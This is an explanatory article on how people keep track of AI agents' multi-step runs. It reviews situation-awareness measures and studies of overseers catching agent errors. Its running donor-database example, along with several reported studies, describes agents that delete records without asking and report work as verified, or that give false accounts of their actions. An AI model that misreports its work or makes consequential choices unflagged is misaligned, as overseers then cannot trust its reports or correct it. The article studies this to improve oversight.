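# Human situation awareness of multi-step AI agent actions

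## Agent runs and the three levels of situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's ability to perceive the relevant facts of a changing situation, understand what they mean and anticipate what follows. Researchers in aviation developed the idea for pilots, and others later applied it to air traffic control, anaesthesia and nuclear power plants. It now matters to people who hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in much the same way. It lists running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents as examples of actions.

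An agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions on a single task. The overseer is the person responsible for following the work and stepping in when needed. Overseers can correct only what they know about, and they seldom look at every action. Some watch the work scroll past and occasionally answer a request for approval, while others leave and come back at the end.

### How a run works

A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the instruction to the final result. Suppose that a charity instructs an agent to move its 8,000 donor records into a new database and then to write to the donors. The agent begins with a plan, a stated set of intended steps and of how they depend on one another:

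1. Export the records from the old database.
2. Back up the exported file.
3. Map the old columns to the new ones.
4. Import the records.
5. Check that the counts match.
6. Email each donor a statement of their gifts.

From then on the agent works in a loop. A language model receives the instruction, the plan and the history of the run so far, and produces either a tool call, which is a command for a piece of software, or a final answer. The software carries out the command and returns an observation, such as a file or an error message, which is added to the text the model receives in the next round. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop from the logs of about 4,300 sessions with two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user's message starts the first round, and tool results start the later ones until the model returns a final answer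 and control passes back to the user.

One planned step can take many rounds, and an observation can force the agent to change its plan. In the charity's run, the import fails because the new database accepts only one record per email address. After reading the error message, the agent adds a step before the import that deletes every record sharing an email address with an earlier record. This removes 300 records, and the import succeeds. The count check then compares the new database with the shortened file, and both contain 7,700 records. The agent emails the donors and writes in its final report that the migration is complete, the duplicates have been removed and the counts have been verified.

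The overseer follows all this through the trace, the record of plan steps, actions, explanations and perhaps screenshots that the software displays. Claude Code and Codex both keep logs that can supply a detailed trace, with the time of every event, the full text of each tool call and its result, and whatever the agent wrote to the user. Both encrypt the text of the model's reasoning, so an overseer can read what the agent did and told the user, but not its reasoning.

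The overseer also cannot easily see what the model retains from earlier in the session or what state the outside world is in. When a session's history nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions, and most replacements happened while the agent was in the middle of its work. The overseer may therefore remember an early instruction in a form that the model no longer has. Unless the overseer opens the charity's new database, he or she learns what it now contains only from the queries that the agent happened to run.

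### How long runs last

Most runs are short. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The growth has been among the longest turns, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The TraceLab logs, which come from 43 developers and run to June 2026, are similarly skewed. Requests averaged 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes, but the median request needed only two tool calls and the top 1% needed at least 113.

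Some runs are far longer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test in which an agent programs while a user inspects the work and asks for changes, includes a session in which the agent took over a thousand steps. The user sent 27 messages and made 332 tool calls just to look at what the agent had done. In an experiment with three programming agents, *Is this machine playing?* (2026) let each run last 30 hours. The developer Juraj Blahunka reports in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026) that his agents built 11 features for his phone app in one night's work of 14.6 hours, though the model was working for only 26% of that time. Another agent, acting as manager, approved each plan and merged each result.

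Agent runs can last longer in business use. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. During these waits, a supplier may raise the price or stop answering. Each time the agent resumes, an overseer has to work out again where the run stands.

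*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests what agents can do, defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, often 50%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so this widely quoted measure reflects the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent may therefore finish a full day's human work in a couple of hours, leaving the overseer with a day's work to understand.

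People are delegating more tasks of that size. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and university researchers, analyzed Codex usage. It found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These estimates come from an automated classifier and cover what users asked for, not whether the agent succeeded.

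### Endsley's definition

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher. She first published it in 1988 and restated it in her chapter of *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a conference volume she edited with Garland. It has three parts: "perception of the elements in the environment" within a "volume of time and space", "comprehension of their meaning", and "projection of their status in the near future". Researchers usually call these levels 1, 2 and 3. They still dispute how much the concept explains, but the three levels are a practical way to ask what an overseer knows.

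In the charity's run, perception means noticing that the plan now has seven steps and that the new one deletes records. This is hard because the step may be one line among a hundred, and the line may read "remove duplicates before import".

Comprehension means working out how the deletion affects the charity. Two records with the same email address can be one donor entered twice or a married couple who share the address. Suppose 60 of the 300 deleted records were true duplicates and the other 240 each belonged to the second partner in a couple. The trace doesn't show this, because the agent matched only on the email address. An overseer who knows the donors could work it out at once by combining what is on the screen with what they remember. Endsley describes this process when she writes that awareness requires a person to combine several pieces of information and judge their relevance to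 a goal, as well as attend to them.

Projection is working out how the deletion will affect later steps. The count check will pass because the agent compares the new database with a file that is already missing the 300 records. The error is a silent defect, one that no failed test, warning or visible oddity reveals. In step 6, 240 people will get no statement, and the charity's yearly total will fall short by the amount they gave. The backup from step 2 can repair everything until the emails go out. After that, the charity can still restore the records but cannot recall the emails.

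An overseer can reach one level of situation awareness without reaching the next. Someone who reads the line about duplicates and takes it for routine tidying has perceived the change but misunderstood it. Endsley traces such failures to limits on attention and working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. Experience eases those limits because an experienced operator has a mental model of the system, which guides their attention to the right places and helps them recognize what familiar patterns mean. But people tend to see what they expect to see, so an overseer who expects a clean-up before an import will read "remove duplicates" as part of that clean-up.

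Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring that knowledge and from the decisions that follow. In an analysis of human error in aircraft accidents that she cites, 26.6% involved poor decisions by crews who seemed to understand their situation well enough. Poor awareness can also go without consequences. An overseer who never noticed the deletion would have come to no harm if no donors had shared an address. Good awareness makes a good outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, and a good outcome is weak evidence that anybody understood the run.

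Situation awareness here means the person's awareness. Writers on AI safety also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's ability to identify facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. A model might score highly on that ability while its overseer has no idea what it is doing.

### Transparency, explanation, trust and workload

Transparency is the degree to which a system makes the relevant facts available in a form that people can use. Charles Billings, in his commentary in the volume by Garland and Endsley, discusses the distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what a fallible person has. Transparency determines the attainable level. If the charity's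 trace contained only the words "preparing data", even the most attentive overseer could not discover the deletion, and the designer would need to fix the trace. If the trace listed all 300 records and the overseer did not open the list, the overseer's actual awareness would fall short of the attainable level. Billings attributes that kind of shortfall to poor presentation or poor training.

An explanation states what the agent did or why. It can inform a person's awareness, but it is not the awareness itself. "I removed duplicate records because the new database rejected them" accurately describes the agent's motive but leaves out the couples. An overseer could read and agree with it without getting any closer to level 2.

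Trust is the overseer's willingness to rely on the agent. Someone who starts a run and goes to bed may trust the agent highly with no awareness of what it is doing, while someone who understands the run well may trust it little. Data on Claude Code users show why trust and awareness need to be measured separately. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions, which looks like growing trust. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but neither rate measures what users knew about the run at the time.

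Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and memory. Endsley argues that awareness and workload vary independently over a wide range, and that awareness is necessarily at risk only when the demands exceed what a person can handle. An overseer who is working hard may keep an accurate picture of the situation or lose track of it because there is too much detail. One with little to do may also know very little, because of boredom or inattention. Designers want overseers to know a great deal with little effort, so a test of the design has to measure awareness as well as effort.

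### How a run differs from a cockpit

Most of what psychologists know about situation awareness comes from cockpits and control rooms, and some of it must be applied to agents with care. An aircraft's altitude changes continuously, so a pilot who looks away for ten seconds can still see the trend. An agent acts in separate steps. By TraceLab's averages, a tool call comes about every 24 seconds, but the spacing is very uneven. Only 4% of tool calls last longer than a minute, yet they account for 85% of the total time tools spend running. The screen may not change for ten minutes during a long test and then show a dozen actions in a few seconds. How long an action stays in view has little to do with its importance. Deleting 300 records, for example, takes an instant. The timing of tool calls also affects when the overseer can intervene. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, a message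 sent while the agent was working reached the model together with the next tool result.

An overseer also has to interpret the plan, because it is written in words. A fuel gauge has one meaning, which the pilot learned in training, but a step such as "clean the data" can mean anything from trimming spaces to deleting people's records, and its wording can stay the same while the operation changes.

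The largest difference is that an agent can redefine its own subtasks. Autopilots sometimes surprise the crew by switching modes, but engineers built those modes and described them in a manual, whereas an agent can write a step that nobody foresaw. Developers are extending this freedom. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex keeps working until the user puts it "to sleep" and creates follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. Cockpit designers can decide years ahead which quantities the crew must watch, but nobody could have designed a display to show the charity's overseer how many couples were lost to a shared email address, because the step that deleted them did not exist until the import failed.

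## Measuring awareness and telling it apart from confidence

People who have lost track of an agent's run often don't know it, so asking whether they followed it is a weak test. Aviation researchers had the same problem with pilots and developed methods that compare what a person believes about a situation with the facts. The two best-known methods ask factual questions, one with the screen hidden and the other with it in view. An easier method asks people to rate their own awareness, but it measures something closer to confidence.

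### Questions with the screen hidden: SAGAT

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know at a moment they did not choose. Researchers first work out which facts an operator needs by breaking the job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information behind each decision. According to *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), which calls this a goal-directed task analysis, researchers then pause the task, black out the screen and ask about all three of Endsley's levels. They score the answers against what was actually happening, and the task resumes. In the experiment for *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), each trial had five rounds of questions, with one question per level about each robot vehicle in every round. Each correct answer earned one point, up to 30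 per trial.

For the donor-records run, a researcher could stop the agent after the count check passes and before the emails go out, and then ask:

1. **Perception:** What did the agent do to the exported file after the first import failed? (It deleted 300 records.)
2. **Comprehension:** Which donors in the old database have no record in the new one? (The second partner in each of 240 couples who share an email address.)
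3. **Projection:** If the run continues, who will get no statement of their gifts? (The same 240 people.)

An agent can add steps during a run, so SAGAT questions have to be based on the things the charity cares about, such as donors, gifts and statements, which stay the same when the plan changes. Someone also has to know the right answers. The researcher knows them in an experiment, having planted the deletion and learned about the couples beforehand, but nobody at the charity knows them in a real run. SAGAT is therefore suited to testing designs and training people, not to live supervision.

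Each SAGAT question gives something away, since an overseer who is asked "who will get no statement?" learns that somebody may not get one. Researchers can mix in questions about steps that went well, but they can hardly ask about the same defect twice. They can also ask only a few questions per pause. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used six yes-or-no questions per level, because a longer list would have left more time for people to forget. Six questions make a coarse scale, and a person who guesses will get about three right. SAGAT also tests memory, so an overseer loses points for failing to recall a fact that they could find in the trace within seconds.

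### Questions with the screen in view: SPAM

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the screen on while controllers answer questions. Francis Durso and his colleagues devised it for air traffic controllers, who look things up constantly and have little reason to memorise them. A signal tells the controller that a question is waiting. The controller accepts it when ready and answers while still working, and the researchers time both steps. A long delay before accepting suggests a high workload. The time from question to answer measures awareness. A controller who knows the fact replies at once, one who knows where to find it takes a little longer, and one who has lost track of the situation has to search.

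SPAM suits agent runs because nobody can hold a hundred tool calls in memory. An overseer who opens the right line of the trace in three seconds knows the run well enough for most purposes. But the method works best for facts that are on the screen. The donors' trace showed the deleted records but contained nothing about marriages, so a quick search would answer the perception question but not the comprehension question. Speed is also ambiguous, because people can be quick and wrong. Since the work continues during questioning, a question can draw the overseer's attention to a problem in time to fix it, and the researcher has then partly created the awareness being measured. Busy people also put questions off, so SPAM may miss the moments when awareness is lowest.

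### Self-rating: SART

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate ten items after the task, usually from 1 to 7. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the three groups. Three items cover demand, meaning how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Four cover supply, the attention the person had available. The last three cover understanding: the quantity and quality of the information and the person's familiarity with the situation. The score is

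awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

With the ratings in each group added up, scores run from −14 to 46. Suppose the charity's overseer found the run calm and familiar, and rated each demand item 2, each supply item 5 and each understanding item 6. The score would be 18 − (6 − 20) = 32, which is high for someone who missed the deletion. Silent defects make this likely because people rate demand as low when nothing visibly goes wrong, and low demand ratings raise the awareness score.

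*Will You Be Aware?* (2025) compared SART self-ratings with answers to factual questions. Thirty people working in augmented reality each went through two incidents, and the researchers used their answers to sort the 60 results into good and poor awareness. SART scores correlated with that sorting at 0.26, so they accounted for about 7% of the variation. When the researchers counted awareness as good only if a person had answered correctly at all three levels, the correlation was not significant. SART is still worth collecting as a record of how aware people feel, because an overseer who feels well informed has no reason to open the list of deleted records.

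### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

All three methods assume that awareness is something people have, separate from how well they perform. In the volume by Garland and Endsley, Billings advises against using situation awareness to explain human error. He cites the psychologist John Flach, who warned that such explanations are circular.

The objection is that an investigator concludes an operator had lost awareness because the operator did the wrong thing, and has no other evidence of the loss. "Lost awareness" therefore only renames the error and does not explain it. For example, the charity's trustees may be told that the overseer let the emails go out because he had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence that he had lost it is that he let the emails go out. Flach did not want to abandon the term, and Billings quotes him as valuing it for marking out a problem to study.

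In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that human-factors researchers often rely on folk models, which are everyday notions presented as science. Their main example was complacency. Folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. No result can prove them wrong, and people soon apply them to situations they were never meant for. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers put less weight on uncertain states of mind and study characteristics of performance.

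Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reply that independent evidence does exist. They cite many experiments that measured awareness through behaviour, physiological signals and ratings, and they argue that awareness is falsifiable as a concept and distinct from performance. Endsley argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that her critics have misread her model.

The reply works for experiments. If a researcher freezes the donor run and the overseer cannot say what happened to the file, that is evidence of poor awareness before any email goes out, and it would be even if the list had contained no couples. The reply does not work for accident reports when nobody questioned the operator at the time. Most real failures of agent oversight will be of this kind, and a report that blames them on "lost awareness" should be read as describing the failure rather than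 its cause.

Whether the concept of situation awareness can be proved wrong depends on what its measures predict. Endsley's meta-analysis of SAGAT and SPAM found strong links between awareness and performance, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, showed that it had averaged only the results that reached or came near statistical significance. In 38 of the papers, they found 241 reported correlations, 117 of which met that criterion. Including the rest lowered the mean correlation from 0.46 to 0.29. Endsley had also scored a paper as fully predictive if it contained at least one significant result. With the typical sample of 24 people, a true correlation of 0.29 has a 41% chance of reaching significance in a single test. A paper that reports three independent tests has about an 80% chance of at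 least one significant result, so high scores were almost guaranteed.

Bakdash (2021) and his co-authors then pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also reports a moderate positive link. These figures partly support both camps. If awareness were only another name for performance, the correlation would be close to 1. A correlation near 0.26 leaves most of the differences in performance unexplained, and a display that raises awareness scores may not help overseers catch more errors, so designers have to measure both awareness and error detection.

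### Awareness spread over people and machines

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker accept much of the criticism but conclude that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Their *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* defines this distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people or devices may hold. Researchers who take this view study transactions, the exchanges that carry information from one part of the system to another. They record which person or device held which information and when, and do not need access to anyone's thoughts.

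*Broken components versus broken systems* illustrates the difference with a 2007 collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, where a truck drove into the path of a passenger train and 11 people on the train died. The official investigation cleared the train, the road, the truck and the warning lights, which left only the driver's failure to respond. A jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues looked at the system around the driver. He had driven the route once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Features of the site hid the train from view, reports of earlier near misses had not reached the people who needed them, and the risk assessment had not rated the crossing as urgent enough for barriers.

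To answer the charge that the theory is circular, Salmon and colleagues explain a system's loss of awareness by calling awareness an emergent property. They call it emergent because nobody can reduce it to individual thinking. This explanation is no easier to test than the claim it replaces. The Kerang analysis is more convincing because an investigator can check each missing transaction.

In the charity's case, the distributed view asks where the information was and where it stopped, rather than why the overseer didn't notice. The agent's log held the rule that matched records on email address alone. The old database held the names and gifts of both partners, and some of the staff knew that many donors were couples. Nothing brought these three pieces of information together before step 6. The remedy might be for the agent to send a message listing deleted records with different first names,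 which would do more than telling the overseer to concentrate.

An agent is also an unusual part of such a system because it selects and words its own reports. Its final report, "duplicates removed and counts verified", was a completed transaction but still misled. The agent can also lose information mid-session, when a summary replaces the history. Investigators therefore have to check what each message contained as well as whether it arrived.

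Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, draws on both traditions to set requirements for AI systems that assist air traffic controllers. Following Endsley's later work, he divides what the person needs to know into the task, the AI system and the coordination between person and system. The charity's overseer needed to know that couples share addresses, that the agent compared only addresses, and that it would send the emails without asking. Hildebrandt warns that agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second agent that checks the first may add less than it seems to.

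Testing the person is still necessary under the distributed view. If the agent's log contains everything but the overseer has read none of it, the information is in the system, but the only person who can stop the emails doesn't have it.

### Confidence and silent defects in "Looks Fine to Me"

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people's confidence in an agent's work matches what they find in it. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom had realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without examining it. One said a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it".

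The main experiment had 36 participants, of whom 6 rated themselves as beginner Python programmers, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each completed six short tasks in which a programming agent wrote one function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the work over, they had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third, with a comment that pointed out the problem. Participants saw their results after the first round.

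One task was to add up members' charges and refunds. The defective code passed the checks but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

The researchers separated three things that people often run together:

- **Perceived oversight** is how confident participants were that the solution met the requirements, and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each on a scale from 1 to 5.
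- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did to check, such as reading code, returning to the requirements, running tests and asking the agent questions.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They gave confidence ratings of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they failed to resolve, or 79%. Average confidence was only slightly higher for resolved defects than for unresolved ones, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. Differences between people were little help in judging who had checked more. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher,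 on average, on the task where they caught it.

In 65 of the 71 misses, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 cases their checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 they tested something that could plausibly go wrong with that particular task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Five times the participant had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant. These five cases resemble a failure of comprehension after successful perception, which counting tests would not have revealed. Four more participants recognised a defect but failed to fix it.

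Python beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects participants resolved. After seeing their first results, participants improved from resolving 10 of 36 defects to 18 of 35, mainly because they chose better tests and interpreted the output better, but their confidence hardly changed.

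Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the resolved tasks (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Software can record time without questioning participants, but fixing a defect takes time as well as finding it, so the study cannot show that participants would have caught more defects by spending longer.

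The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses, and heartbeat and breathing with a watch. Such signals appeal to researchers because recording them doesn't interrupt the task, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed them in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* because it was unclear which ones track awareness. In this study, none reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes came to rest less often per minute when they resolved the defect. But among the 16 participants who caught one defect and missed one, their eyes came to rest more often per minute when they caught it. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish resolved from unresolved defects, or correct code from defective code. The researchers averaged these measures over whole tasks, so they could have missed a brief reaction.

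A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are very small, with the 24 cases coming from 12 people and the 11 from six, so three more successes would have raised the lower rate from 9% to 36%. The defects also varied in difficulty. Participants caught the hardest in 1 of 12 attempts and the easiest in 9 of 12. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for difficulty (p = 0.020), but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, one correct task may be enough to undo the caution that a failure produces.

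### What a found error says about awareness

*Looks Fine to Me* and most other studies of people overseeing agents, including Microsoft's experiments with traces, measure how well participants find errors. A participant who repairs the refund rule has almost certainly perceived the problem and understood it. A miss is harder to interpret. The participant may never have looked at the relevant line, may have misunderstood it, or may have decided that the task wasn't worth the effort, as one participant said of these low-stakes exercises. A count of missed errors doesn't distinguish these causes, which need different remedies.

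Correctly approving a task the agent got right is even weaker evidence of awareness, because an overseer who approves everything without reading it would do the same. The programmers also did not have to anticipate the agent's actions, because it had finished before they began checking. The results are therefore good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has caught an error, but only indirect evidence of how well people follow a run of a hundred steps.

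A direct test would combine the methods. In the donor run, researchers could pause the agent before step 6, ask the overseer the three questions with a confidence rating for each answer, and then record whether he or she stops the emails. An overseer who is sure that every donor has a record is confidently wrong at level 2. If the overseer knows about the missing couples but lets the emails go out anyway, better awareness will not fix the problem.

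## Seeing and understanding what the agent has done

Someone can read every line of a trace and still have the facts wrong because the trace contains an error or omits something. Some people miss a fact on the screen because they are looking at a different part of it. Others see everything they need but misjudge what it means, often by accepting an answer because the steps that led to it look sensible.

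### Traces that don't match what happened

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person follows along. In one task, participants had the agent add a pizza to an online shopping cart. One participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

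Such mismatches are possible because a trace combines automatic logs of each command and its result with descriptions the agent writes, which can go beyond the evidence. An agent might click "add to cart" three times and describe three items as added when the shop has registered only two. The only way to find out is to look in the cart. In the donor run, "counts verified" was also the agent's own description.

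Users often complain about false accounts of this kind. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of the total:

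- False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3%. One user learned only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.
- False statements about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a file existed or a service was running, made up 3.2%.
- False statements about its own tools made up 3.1%. One agent told its user that it could not send email when it had a connection to Gmail.
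- References that did not match their source made up 0.8%.

These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. People post about experiences that annoyed them, the sample leaned towards programming communities, and the automatic classifier missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified. The count also excludes false reports that users never discovered.

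Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read short scenarios about five of the categories and rated them. Participants expected failures that seemed more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). False accounts of the agent's actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether people notice these failures, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but this is partly circular because people can only report failures they noticed.

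People also do not reliably remember what agents have done. When asked at the start to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants gave a specific example of such a failure, and the examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants had read the scenarios, each category was recognised from experience by at least one of them. An organisation that asks its staff whether agents have ever misled them will probably undercount the cases.

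Participants usually dealt with misrepresentation by checking the agent's work by hand. One no longer relied on the agent's summary and routinely read the "diff", a list of exact changes to files, before accepting the work. This is a good habit because the software computes the diff from the files themselves, but a diff does not show whether the program works.

### Choices the overseer never hears about

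A fully accurate trace can still leave the overseer unaware of choices the agent made. Instructions never settle every detail, so an agent makes many small choices during a run, and it may not present them as choices. For example, the charity had never said that an email address identifies a person, but the donor agent decided this without asking.

Another task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set shows how arbitrary these choices can be. Participants asked the agent how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. The answer depends on which days the family goes, because ticket prices varied by day, and on whether they live in Washington State. The agent assumed that they did not. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because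 they happened to be watching at the right moment. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state. The difference apparently came from the layout of the websites, since the museum listed all its prices on one page while the aquarium required visitors to tick a box to claim residency.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test about consequential choices that agents do not bring to the user's attention. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, the agent's end-of-session clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked AI models to identify the decision that the agent should have referred to the user.

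One or two passages from the record were enough to establish each decision, but the records averaged about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), roughly the length of a short novel. The best of eight models, using software that organised the record into linked activities, found at least one of the right passages in 61 of the 100 sessions. All eight models also worked from the unorganised record, and the researchers broke down three models' results by session length. The average for those three fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest.

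These scores measure AI monitors and are not direct evidence about people, who may know at once that a deletion matters to them. But the scores do suggest that a choice can be recorded in a trace and still be very hard to notice. The test's real sessions also contain only decisions that a user eventually noticed. This gap is hard to avoid, and the decisions nobody noticed may be worse.

Another part of the test shows why automatic checks don't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues planted 500 changes in 100 programs. Each change altered a documented behaviour, but every existing test still passed. For example, a program that graded answers originally accepted only exact matches, and the altered version accepted answers with a similar meaning. Both versions run without errors and produce a score, but the scores mean different things.

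### Watching two panels at once

Many interfaces for browsing agents split the screen, with the agent's text on one side and its live actions on the other. This display provides more information, but a person can read only one panel at a time. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed 22 people using one. The websites in the study contained dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent at the time.

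Most participants moved their attention between the panels, and some relied on the text alone. Eight described switching back and forth and often missing an action because the page had already changed. The text showed what the agent was doing but not why, so 13 participants had to guess its reasons. One assumed it had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that this guesswork distracted participants from the web page, where the manipulation was.

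Participants also tended to look only where the agent acted, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. Four said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Two inspected only the browser tab it had opened. Another participant said of the products the agent passed over, "I did not even see other ones." One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small.

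When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered no in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did alone. Their results were nevertheless better under oversight. Of the 16 dark patterns, participants avoided ten more often when overseeing the agent, four equally often and two less often. (Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, which seems to count the ties as improvements.)

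The results were better partly because participants often stopped a run when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, which could avoid a trap they hadn't recognised. The agent also contributed, since in an earlier test without an overseer Operator had avoided 11 of the dark patterns and paused to ask about the other five. The study is therefore a clear case of good outcomes alongside poor awareness. It is less certain how much the split screen contributed to the poor awareness, because a person watching a recording cannot scroll to the products that the agent ignored.

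### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

The experiments with Magentic-UI examined how people perceived what an agent did and then judged whether its answer was right. The interface gives overseers extensive information, showing the plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions next to the live browser and a series of screenshots. Clicking on an action brings up the matching screenshot.

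In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company started three tasks at the same time and thought aloud while the agent worked. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts. Five of ten attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe website failed, mostly because the agent did not scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. The aquarium task went wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

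The agents in these studies ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their error rates are out of date, but the way people checked the work is still informative. Several participants looked only at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants found the text, plans and screenshots long and repetitive, and some asked for a clearer view of what had changed in a revised plan. One said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed.

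Judging an answer was also difficult because participants' standards changed. Some added items to the order after seeing the menu, or changed the format they wanted after seeing the output. One participant noticed that one of the six recipes was missing but considered five good enough. An overseer in this position has to both understand the agent's work and decide what would count as success.

In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged finished answers from an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. The Flowchart focused on the process, showing the main actions as connected boxes. The Citation summary was a short written justification with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification focused on the outcome, listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions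 the agent had made. All participants could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

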